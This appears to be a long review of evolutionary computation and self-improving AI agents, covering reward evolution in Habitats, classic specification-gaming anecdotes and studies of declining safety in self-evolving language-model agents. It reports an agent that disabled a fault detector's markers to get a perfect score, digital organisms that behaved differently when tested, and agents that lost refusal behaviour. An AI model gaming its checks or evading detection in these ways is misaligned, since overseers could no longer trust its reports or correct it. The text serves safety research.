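Selection produced these social preferences without anyone specifying them, but the researchers had set up conditions that favored cooperation. They either decided which agents would meet or selected reward functions by the group's total score. They also let every agent see exactly how much reward the others were getting, which real agents usually can't see. With separate rewards and random partners, evolution mostly produced selfishness, as evolutionary theory predicts.

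### Habitats: evolving goals without a task

A fixed reward function can become a poor guide when the environment changes, so *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) tests RULE, an algorithm that keeps updating agents' rewards, in a simplified ecosystem. It is also hard to decide what an agent should pursue when nobody knows which tasks it will later face. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that evolves a collection of goals.

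Each member of the population pairs a reward function, written as a short Python program, with a policy trained to score well on it. Only the reward programs mutate. Every new program gets a fresh policy, which trains for a fixed time and then never changes.

The system next runs every policy under every reward function and records the scores in a grid, the cross-fitness matrix. A population of 20 pairs would yield 400 scores. If F[i, j] is the score of policy i under reward j, then F[i, i] is how well policy i does on the reward it trained for. The pair survives if

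F[i, i] = max over k of F[k, i], and F[i, i] > F[random, i].

A policy must do at least as well on its own reward as every other policy in the population, and better than one that acts at random. It can fail the first condition because training is short, and a policy trained on a different reward may turn out to be better at it. When that happens, the system removes both the policy and its reward function.

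A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main runs, then produces new reward functions in two roles. As the Planner, it receives the survivors, the grid and two summary figures. The first, specialist quality, is the average score of policies on their own rewards, rescaled from 0 to 1. The second, behavioural diversity, measures how much the policies' rows of scores differ. The Planner decides how many new rewards to request, chooses up to three parents for each and writes an instruction. It is prompted to favour radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low, and simpler rewards when the policies are diverse but learning badly.

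As the Mutator, the model turns each instruction into code. Its prompt says that original objectives such as winning are "COMPLETELY DISREGARDED". If a program fails a syntax check or a test run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

Bolouri and colleagues tried the system in a card game with no rules for winning and with three simulated bodies: a cart with a pole on it, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". They compared it with two simpler methods. Direct Mutation has no Planner and passes surviving rewards straight to the Mutator, while Independent Generation writes each new reward without any parents. The final populations had these levels of behavioural diversity, averaged over three runs:

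| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Habitats also had the highest average specialist quality at the end (0.85, against 0.82 and 0.75), although Direct Mutation did better over the runs as a whole.

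The gap in diversity is less impressive than it looks, because the Planner could see the diversity score and had instructions to respond when it was low, while the other two methods had neither. Each method's score also depends on the reward functions it wrote for itself, so the three scores aren't on a common scale, as Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore added a test that was the same for all three methods. Before evolution began, they chose ten card tasks, such as playing cards in ascending order or building a full house, and kept them out of the evolutionary process. They drew 15 surviving policies at random from each final population and trained a controller to choose which of the 15 should act at each step. Its opponent was a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. With ties counted as half a win, the controller using Habitats policies won 47%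 of the comparisons after 5,000 episodes of training and 62% after 10,000. At 10,000 episodes, it won 53% with Direct Mutation policies and 47% with Independent Generation policies.

This is better evidence that the evolved behaviour is useful, but the advantage is modest. On three of the ten tasks, the Habitats controller had a higher average score at 10,000 episodes than the policy trained from scratch. It had the same score on five and a lower one on two. The comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the policies. Some of the tasks also closely resemble goals that had already evolved. Habitats had produced rewards for sorting cards, collecting three of a kind and making "sandwiches" (two equal cards around a different one), and all three ideas appear among the ten tasks.

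### Which goals evolved, and which disappeared

Many of the evolved card goals look like puzzles a person might invent. One rewarded the agent when the card in its hand and the three on the table added up to fifteen. Later goals often built on earlier ones. A reward for three cards in ascending order led to one that also required equal spacing, and then to one that required consecutive numbers. The cheetah learned to crawl on its belly, jump on the spot and gallop backwards.

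Bolouri and colleagues stress that nobody gave the system a target behaviour. However, the description of the cheetah given to the language model listed running backward among its examples of possible objectives, and the prompts called for "interesting" behaviour. Much of the variety in the goals probably came from these hints and from what the model had learned from human writing about games and movement.

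Goals also disappeared, sometimes several at once. In one card run, a policy trained on a reward called the Composite Arithmetic Solver, which combined products with evenly spaced sequences, outperformed four specialists at their own goals. It displaced the policies for sorting, equal spacing, divisible pairs and consecutive runs, and the population shrank to a few broadly successful behaviours. The Planner and Mutator then generated goals involving prime numbers, divisibility, and odd and even cards, and variety recovered. A similar takeover happened later in a second run, and the third run had none. Bolouri and colleagues credit the recovery to the Planner, but a couple of episodes are weak evidence for that.

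The four goals vanished because a more capable policy happened to do better on them, not because anything was wrong with them. The survival rule has no way to keep a goal for its own sake, so any of the four would have disappeared even if somebody had cared about it.

### What the survival rule leaves out

The survival rule depends on whether a policy can learn a goal in the time allowed and whether another policy is already better at it, not on whether anyone wants the goal. In the cart-and-pole world, Habitats evolved one reward for balancing the pole upright and another for letting it hang down while the cart cruised along the track. The rule treats both rewards alike, although a hanging pole counts as a failure in the usual version of the task.

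That is harmless in a simulation, and reasonable if the aim is to collect as many skills as possible. It would be riskier with agents that had access to a company's computers. A reward for deleting files would pass the same test if an agent could learn to do it and no other policy deleted more. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, a reward that made agents lose would have died out, because winning was a standard independent of the reward. In Habitats, human preferences enter only through the prompts and the language model's training, and the system doesn't check the surviving goals against those preferences.

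Better language models may widen the range of goals that people would have to check. When Bolouri and colleagues ran the card game with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model they tried, final diversity reached 0.80. This was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and more than twice as high as with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The policies still learned their own goals almost perfectly.

The evidence so far comes from four simulated environments and three random seeds, and the results varied considerably between seeds. In the card game, Habitats' final diversity was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The main runs were also short, lasting 15 generations in the card game and six in the other environments, although Habitats remained the most diverse method when the researchers extended them to 30 and ten generations. The methods used different amounts of total compute because their populations grew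 to different sizes. Bolouri and colleagues don't claim to have achieved unbounded open-ended evolution.

They warn that, outside controlled simulations, a system that generates its own objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in how people evaluate it, or reduce human oversight. They recommend sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, and reliable ways to halt the agents and undo changes for any real-world use. They also want a human to approve an agent before deployment. This would be the first time anyone had to consider whether the agent's goal was good. The code is public, so other people will decide whether to follow this advice.

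## What surprises has evolutionary computation recorded?

People who breed programs and simulated creatures on computers often end up with something that scores well but isn't what they wanted. For decades they mostly told each other about it in person, because an exploited bug is rarely a publishable result. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which a journal published in 2020. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts come from people who worked on the experiments.

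The collection groups the anecdotes by kind of surprise: a fitness criterion that didn't match the researchers' intention, a hidden bug, a solution better than they expected, or a resemblance to living things. Grouping them by cause is more useful for thinking about selected goals, because a bad measure and a faulty simulator need different remedies.

### Measures that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped for walking or crawling, and scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The population evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which falling turns into speed without any working legs. Some creatures also somersaulted to travel further. Sims removed the advantage of falling by letting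 each creature settle before measuring its movement.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced motionless towers. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now did almost ten times better, which looked like a breakthrough. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

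GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, favours candidate repairs that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files. With nothing to compare, the scoring code gave every program full marks, so selection could no longer distinguish between them.

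In a fourth case, agents used the order in which objects appeared as a proxy for whether they were food. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were food every generation so that no agent could inherit the answer. The high-scoring networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by alternating between eating and refusing. They solved the problem by randomising the order.

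### Errors in the simulated world

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on a cable that catches aircraft as they land on a carrier. He sensibly required controllers to stop the aircraft while putting little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the faulty simulator recorded no stress for landings that would have been disastrous.

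Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by updating simple bodies less often. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between updates. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which gave the robots extra energy, and they vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size and change the timing rule.

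A physical machine built from either design would fail in its first real trial. For a software agent, though, a bug in its environment is a real feature of the place where it operates. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. These wins counted under the competition's rules, although the network hadn't learned to play the game well.

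### Populations that got around an intervention

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks were run faster, so they could copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to hold replication rates steady to study another trait. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again.

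Ofria tested mutants in an environment that always supplied the same inputs, and the test deleted those that replicated faster there. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly elsewhere. This needs no intention to deceive, because the test had become part of the selection process and did not delete mutants that were faster only outside it.

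Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half its descendants could then copy themselves faster. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

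In a less troubling example, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm only to push a small box around a table. Instead, controllers evolved that made the arm hit the box in just the right way to force the gripper's fingers open, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

An intervention can also fail to remove a trait that people would want to keep. In the Aevol simulator, researchers evolved organisms that secreted a substance helpful to their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations quickly stopped secreting it. In others, the genes for secretion overlapped with genes for essential metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually harmed the organism too. Those populations kept cooperating even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times from the same starting point.

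### Useful inventions

Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from a broken leg. They first used simulated evolution to find the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. In the case where no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed would make walking impossible, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

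The elbow-walker satisfied its criterion as literally as Sims's falling creatures satisfied theirs. The researchers welcomed it because they wanted a wide range of gaits, whereas Sims had wanted active movement. Selection could not act on this difference because it lay only in what people wanted.

Some evolved designs worked well, but only under conditions that nobody had meant to specify. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. It worked only at temperatures like those in his laboratory, and it depended on quirks of that chip. When he disabled components that seemed disconnected, its performance fell.

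Other inventions helped one agent at another's expense. Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and gave them blue lights. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue at the poison. In other runs, robots lit up after finding food but hid behind the food. The researchers had stated the criterion correctly, but when robots competed, they could gain an advantage by misleading others or concealing information.

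The written criterion may not be the only thing that affects which programs leave successors. Early researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing, and that much of the new code did nothing. This useless code didn't raise a program's own score, but it made the program's offspring more likely to keep that score, because a random change was less likely to hit anything important. Over time, the useless code slowed improvement because most mutations no longer had any effect.

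### Tierra, where only copying counted

In the cases so far, people had a goal against which they could judge the result. But Thomas Ray set no fitness criterion in Tierra, an artificial world he developed in 1990. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he set aside memory for about 60,000 instructions and put in a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The programs took turns using the processor. Once they filled 80% of the memory, the system began to remove them, starting mostly with the old ones and those that made the most errors. Random changes to the code created variation.

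Parasites were possible because programs could read and run their neighbours' code, though they could write only in their own memory. The ancestor marked its parts with short patterns, including 1110 for its end and 1100 for its copying routine. One flipped bit could turn 1100 into 1110. A mutant with this change measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a short offspring without a copying routine. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but when it was next to a complete program, it found the missing pattern there and used its neighbour's routine to copy itself.

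Later, 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Parasites died out, leaving a population of close relatives, and programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Finally, cheats as short as 27 instructions appeared between these cooperators and captured the processor as one neighbour passed it to the next. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had "no idea" such variety would appear.

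The parasites left many copies of themselves, so none of this was a malfunction. Parasitism could count as a failure only by an outside standard, which Ray had deliberately left out.

Ray's rules still influenced which programs flourished. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) write in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that Tierra selected only for rapid copying, which produced shorter and shorter programs. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to Messenger. But short programs had this advantage because of how Ray shared out processor time. When he gave more of it to large programs, programs usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. When he made the rule neutral, programs stayed close to their original size for a long time, then jumped to between about 400 and 800 instructions.

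### When the evaluator is wrong

Many of the anecdotes involve a mistaken score. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show what extra search does in that situation. The model starts with a large lineage in which a fraction f of individuals takes action A and the rest take action B. In each generation, A succeeds with probability p, and otherwise B succeeds. Each individual that took the successful action leaves m offspring, and the others leave none. The lineage's size is multiplied by mf if A succeeds and by m(1 − f) if B succeeds.

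Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always took the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed, so it needs some individuals taking each. Growth regret is the expected growth that a lineage loses per generation by behaving in any other way:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the environment rewards action A half the time, so p = 0.5, but an evaluator's target is 0.8. A lineage that reaches the target has a regret of

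0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.223 nats a generation.

If each successful individual leaves two offspring, a lineage with f = 0.5 always stays the same size. A lineage with f = 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.6 when A succeeds and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when B does. After one generation of each, it is at 64% of its original size, a geometric mean factor of 0.8 per generation. The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223.

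Lo and Zhao then let the lineage direct its own improvement. In each generation it produces several variants of its behaviour, an evaluator keeps the one closest to its target, and learning closes part of the remaining gap to that target. When the target was correct, their simulated populations took about 22 generations to reduce regret to 1% of its starting value through learning alone. They took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 4.1 with five.

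Their Theorem 5 covers the case where the target is wrong. The lineage approaches the wrong behaviour at the same long-run rate as it would the right one, and adding variants speeds up the approach. Its true regret tends towards the regret of the target itself (0.223 nats in the example), which more search doesn't reduce.

The problem would not show in the evaluator's scores. If the lineage had started at f = 0.2, its true regret would also have begun at 0.223, fallen as the behaviour approached 0.5, and risen again on the way to 0.8. The evaluator would still have recorded an improvement in every generation.

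The loss is permanent only for the lineage that follows the evaluator. The theorem assumes that some of the population already has the best behaviour and keeps it. That group outgrows the other lineage, and the regret of the whole population eventually disappears. The correction is slower when the evaluator's mistake is smaller, because the better lineage has less of an advantage. In the example, the population's regret would eventually halve about every 1.6 generations, but with a target of 0.55 instead of 0.8, each halving would take about 69 generations. If no member of the population had the best behaviour at the start, the correction could not happen, because the model has no mutation to introduce that behaviour.

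The model is much simpler than the anecdotes. It represents behaviour as a single number, and every variant moves towards the target, so nothing like a deleted answer file can occur. "Best" also means best for growth. Natural selection shifts a population towards whatever produces more offspring in its environment, which in Tierra included parasitism. If people wanted something else, selection would not shift the population towards it.

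### How much the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. Their collection can't establish how common, because they asked for surprising stories and then chose the best ones. It also leaves out any exploits that nobody noticed, which makes surprise look rarer than it is. They suggest surveying researchers next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gathers similar stories from across machine learning, which shows that evolutionary methods aren't the only source of such surprises, but it is also a collection of anecdotes.

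*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) gives a better idea of how routine the problem is, though no exact rate. It studied people using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluation function scores them. The system often failed by exploiting the evaluation. In one case, it created a new type of list and changed what the list's length meant. A second AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began and caught many common ones, but others still often emerged during the search.

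Many of the older flaws were easy to fix once somebody had noticed them. GenProg produced working repairs after its developers changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour. Other fixes only exposed the next flaw. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

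### What would people miss in a more complex system?

Several researchers became suspicious because a score was too good. Feldt knew that landing an aircraft was hard, so he doubted the instant success. That clue depends on knowing roughly how well a legitimate solution should do. It would be much weaker for problems that no person has solved, where a sudden improvement might be a real discovery.

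Inspection revealed other flaws. The falling creatures were obvious on video, and the networks that ignored their food had so few connections that the shortcut was visible in their structure. A modern network can have billions of connections, so its structure would be unlikely to reveal such a shortcut. Changing the order of food and poison would still have exposed it, but only if somebody had suspected that the order mattered.

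Sometimes only an expert could tell that an evolved solution was wrong. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, judging them by a standard criterion from geology. The maps scored very well, and the experimenters were delighted until a specialist saw that the maps showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no geologist would accept.

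Ofria's organisms would probably have been the hardest to catch. He noticed them because he was also measuring replication outside the test, and the two sets of results disagreed. If he had relied on the test alone, he would have seen no change. A developer who can judge a system only by its test results could miss a change in the same way. Lo and Zhao cite a recent case with a similar weakness, in which a descendant of the self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect a fault.

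## What happens to safe behaviour when language-model agents evolve?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running code. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights and on the agent's instructions, memories, tools and workflow (the steps it follows). Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that change some of these parts themselves and keep the changes that score well. Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can measure whether agents still refuse them after these changes.

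Safety can decline through drift or selection. If the score ignores safety, nothing removes changes that weaken it, so they can build up by drift. If unsafe variants score higher, selection spreads them. In Price's equation, drift would appear in the transmission term, and selection against safety would appear as a negative covariance between safety and fitness. Starting to measure safety may be enough to counter drift, but if unsafe behaviour scores higher, somebody has to change how behaviour is scored.

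### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical AI, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. At each step, the system chooses an agent as the parent, and a separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, and the resulting child takes a coding test. The underlying language model never changes. Every child that can still edit code joins a permanent archive, however low its score.

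The archive supplies the next parents. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has n working children, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the better agent has nine children, its weight is 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

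After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive seems to have mattered a good deal, since a version that kept only the latest agent reached just 23% on SWE-bench. Another version, which always chose the highest scorer as parent, reached 39.7%.

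Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in these agents, which ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). But the benchmarks measured only coding, so we can infer little about safety from the gains.

People also kept control of the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Later systems vary the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

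### A cheat that outscored the honest repair

When given very long input, the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one log it listed six passing tests, although it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues ran the system again on three tasks, this time scoring agents on how well they fixed this fault. Their software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

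Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different format, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. A comment in its new code describes this as an ordinary format change, so we can't tell whether the model meant to evade the check. The agents could not see the checking code, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could see it.

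Selection here worked against the property the researchers wanted, because the cheat scored higher than the repair. This is only one case from one run, but it closely resembles the older anecdotes about evolved programs that exploited their tests.

### When nothing rewards refusal

A broader study looked for side effects of ordinary self-improvement. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful results. They examined changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. For three of these routes, they measured how often a system refused 160 requests for malicious code:

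| What changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder, smaller version | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder, larger version | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero trains a model on coding problems that the model sets for itself. The models became less safe even though this training data contained nothing openly harmful. In the four models tested, the share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Repeated measurements over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline.

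SE-Agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved summaries of its strategies. Reading those summaries made it much more likely to write malicious code, even though its weights never changed.

Drift is the simplest explanation for both results, because the systems were improving at ordinary coding and nothing rewarded them for refusing. Absolute-Zero is also a single model that learns, not a population whose better variants get copied, so it is evidence about unguarded self-improvement more than about selection.

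AFlow tried 20 rounds of changes to a workflow and kept the version that scored best on a coding benchmark. That version wrote three solutions independently and then picked one. When the request was for malware, the picking step sometimes chose a detailed, working program over a harmless simulation. If the same step raised the coding score, selection indirectly favoured less safe behaviour, even though the benchmark contained no harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of only the first and final workflows, so we can't check whether higher-scoring variants were generally less safe.

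In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could build a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, agents did the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When agents had to package public code that contained hidden malicious instructions, even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. These results for tools do not show a decline in safety, because there is no earlier measurement to compare them with.

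Another memory experiment shows selection against safety more directly. The researchers gave agents 40 hand-written histories of past actions and their ratings. In one case, a medical agent whose history showed high ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories.

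In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply by round 60. The feedback favoured one habit over another within a single agent. The experiments show that this can happen, but the researchers designed the situations to tempt the agents, so the rates of unsafe behaviour may not apply to normal use.

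Simple remedies partly restored safe behaviour. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64% before it began training itself.

### Is the decline inevitable?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving on its own, in complete isolation from people, without its safety changing. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In the subtitle, they describe safety by human standards as "always vanishing" in self-evolving AI societies.

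The proof represents safety as an ideal probability distribution over everything the agents could write, with nearly all the probability on safe text. In each round, the agents generate text, may filter it by their own criteria, and retrain on a sample of N pieces. Isolation means no new information about the ideal enters after the start. The proof measures the loss of safety as the distance between the ideal distribution and the agents' actual one, using the same kind of formula as growth regret.

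The first step shows that the agents' information about the ideal can never increase. It can stay the same, so this step alone doesn't prove that any information is lost.

The second step of the proof calculates the chance that the sample misses a kind of safe behaviour. If the behaviour makes up a share q of the agents' output, a sample of N texts will miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 texts, that is about 37% with a sample of 1,000 and about 0.005% with a sample of 10,000. The proof assumes that when the sample contains neither a behaviour nor anything similar to it, retraining tends to make the behaviour rarer still. This resembles genetic drift, in which a rare variant disappears because its few carriers happen not to reproduce.

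The theorem therefore applies once some important safe behaviour has already become rare. It doesn't show that every isolated society reaches that point, and Wang and colleagues claim in their corollary only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety. Their measure also gets worse if agents give only safe answers but fewer kinds of them, which isn't necessarily dangerous. The proof identifies a plausible way for safety to decline, but it doesn't show that safety always declines.

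The paper also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder (entropy) increases in an isolated system. The analogy fits awkwardly because one of the failures described on Moltbook is an agent repeating the same stock reply, which is a decrease in disorder.

The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected conversations. In one, agents developed an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and in another they joined a discussion about destroying human civilisation. These examples can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it is increasing. They also show agents influencing each other through conversation, whereas the theorem is about retraining.

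In a separate experiment, researchers ran two isolated systems for 20 rounds using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned from answering them. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries of their discussions. The researchers then tested the agents on 50 harmful requests, using text designed to defeat refusals. In the question-and-answer system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less truthful, and the one that stored summaries declined faster.

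These results look like drift, since the systems had no outside check on safety. But the experiment had no comparison group with outside feedback, so it doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. The attack was also already working well before the agents began to evolve, with a starting score of 3.6 out of 5.

### Old scores can keep unsafe programs running

An unsafe program may stay in use even after a test detects its failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. Each run began with a correct program, which a language model edited repeatedly to make the program use fewer resources. The researchers recorded unauthorised actions separately. A program also had to complete permitted work, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

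A program could save money by remembering a permission and rechecking it only when an access token's version number changed. This was safe at first. After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced permissions that could be revoked elsewhere without changing that number. Of 72 histories, 22 then had an unsafe program, and GPT-5.6 Sol had edited all 22. The original program, which checked permission every time, remained correct in every history.

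The researchers then varied two decisions independently: whether a program had to pass the new tests before becoming the parent of further edits, and whether it had to pass them before it could run. The table counts unsafe programs among the 432 selections of each kind made after the change:

| Tests for parents | Tests for running | Unsafe parents | Unsafe running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 47 | 132 |
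| New | Old | 0 | 132 |
| Old | New | 46 | 0 |
| New | New | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the parent programs did not change which program ran, because the system still chose it by the old scores. Those scores rated the unsafe program as both efficient and correct.

The same thing happened in 48 longer histories that used selection components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. After 100 rounds of editing, choosing programs by their old scores led to 22 unsafe choices, although each of those archives contained a correct program. Choosing by current scores removed all 22. On additional tests with new combinations of events, however, six of the 48 programs chosen by current scores were unsafe, compared with 24 of those chosen by old scores.

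Selection worked against safety here because the scores were outdated. Remembering permissions was a harmless shortcut until the rules changed, but the old scores kept rewarding it afterwards.

Another failure, which involved no selection, occurred when the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests. A common rule then left the current program running. This restored safety in none of 14 such cases, while switching back to the original program restored it in all 14.

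Repairs worked better when language models edited the original program rather than the failed one. In a test of both approaches on the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed version, compared with one after six rounds of editing the original. The size of the difference depended on which model did the editing.

Strict checks did not prevent useful improvement. Programs that had to pass every test still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers knew exactly which actions were permitted and had a correct program to fall back on. It would be much harder to write such a complete test for whether an assistant should refuse a request.

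### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) anticipated several of these problems in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They asked whether people could keep an open-ended search safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They compared two societies trying to invent a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency controls research so tightly that progress suffers.

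Their analysis separates what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Researchers have clearly observed a gap between the first two, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine rewarded an agent for disabling a detector. Ecoffet and colleagues expected such gaps to be harder to control in open-ended search, because its rewards are often only guesses about what will eventually lead to something useful. None of the newer experiments tests this by comparing open-ended search with ordinary optimisation.

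Ecoffet and colleagues also warned that agents might pursue proxies that stop making sense when the environment changes. Human hunger, for example, helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity. The remembered permissions failed in a similar way, although they were part of a program, not something an agent wanted. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) extends the concern to the controls, which may work early on and later become ineffective, as the outdated scores did.

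The evidence is mixed on whether these failures can be predicted. AFlow's final workflow looked harmless, and the customer-service agent changed suddenly after one rating. But safety declined in all four Absolute-Zero models, which suggests that some of these failures are regular enough to anticipate.

It is also uncertain how much creativity people must give up for control. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when it could return to low-scoring ancestors, which supports leaving a search some freedom. The permission experiments combined strict checks with large savings, but their editors were making one kind of program cheaper, which required little creativity.

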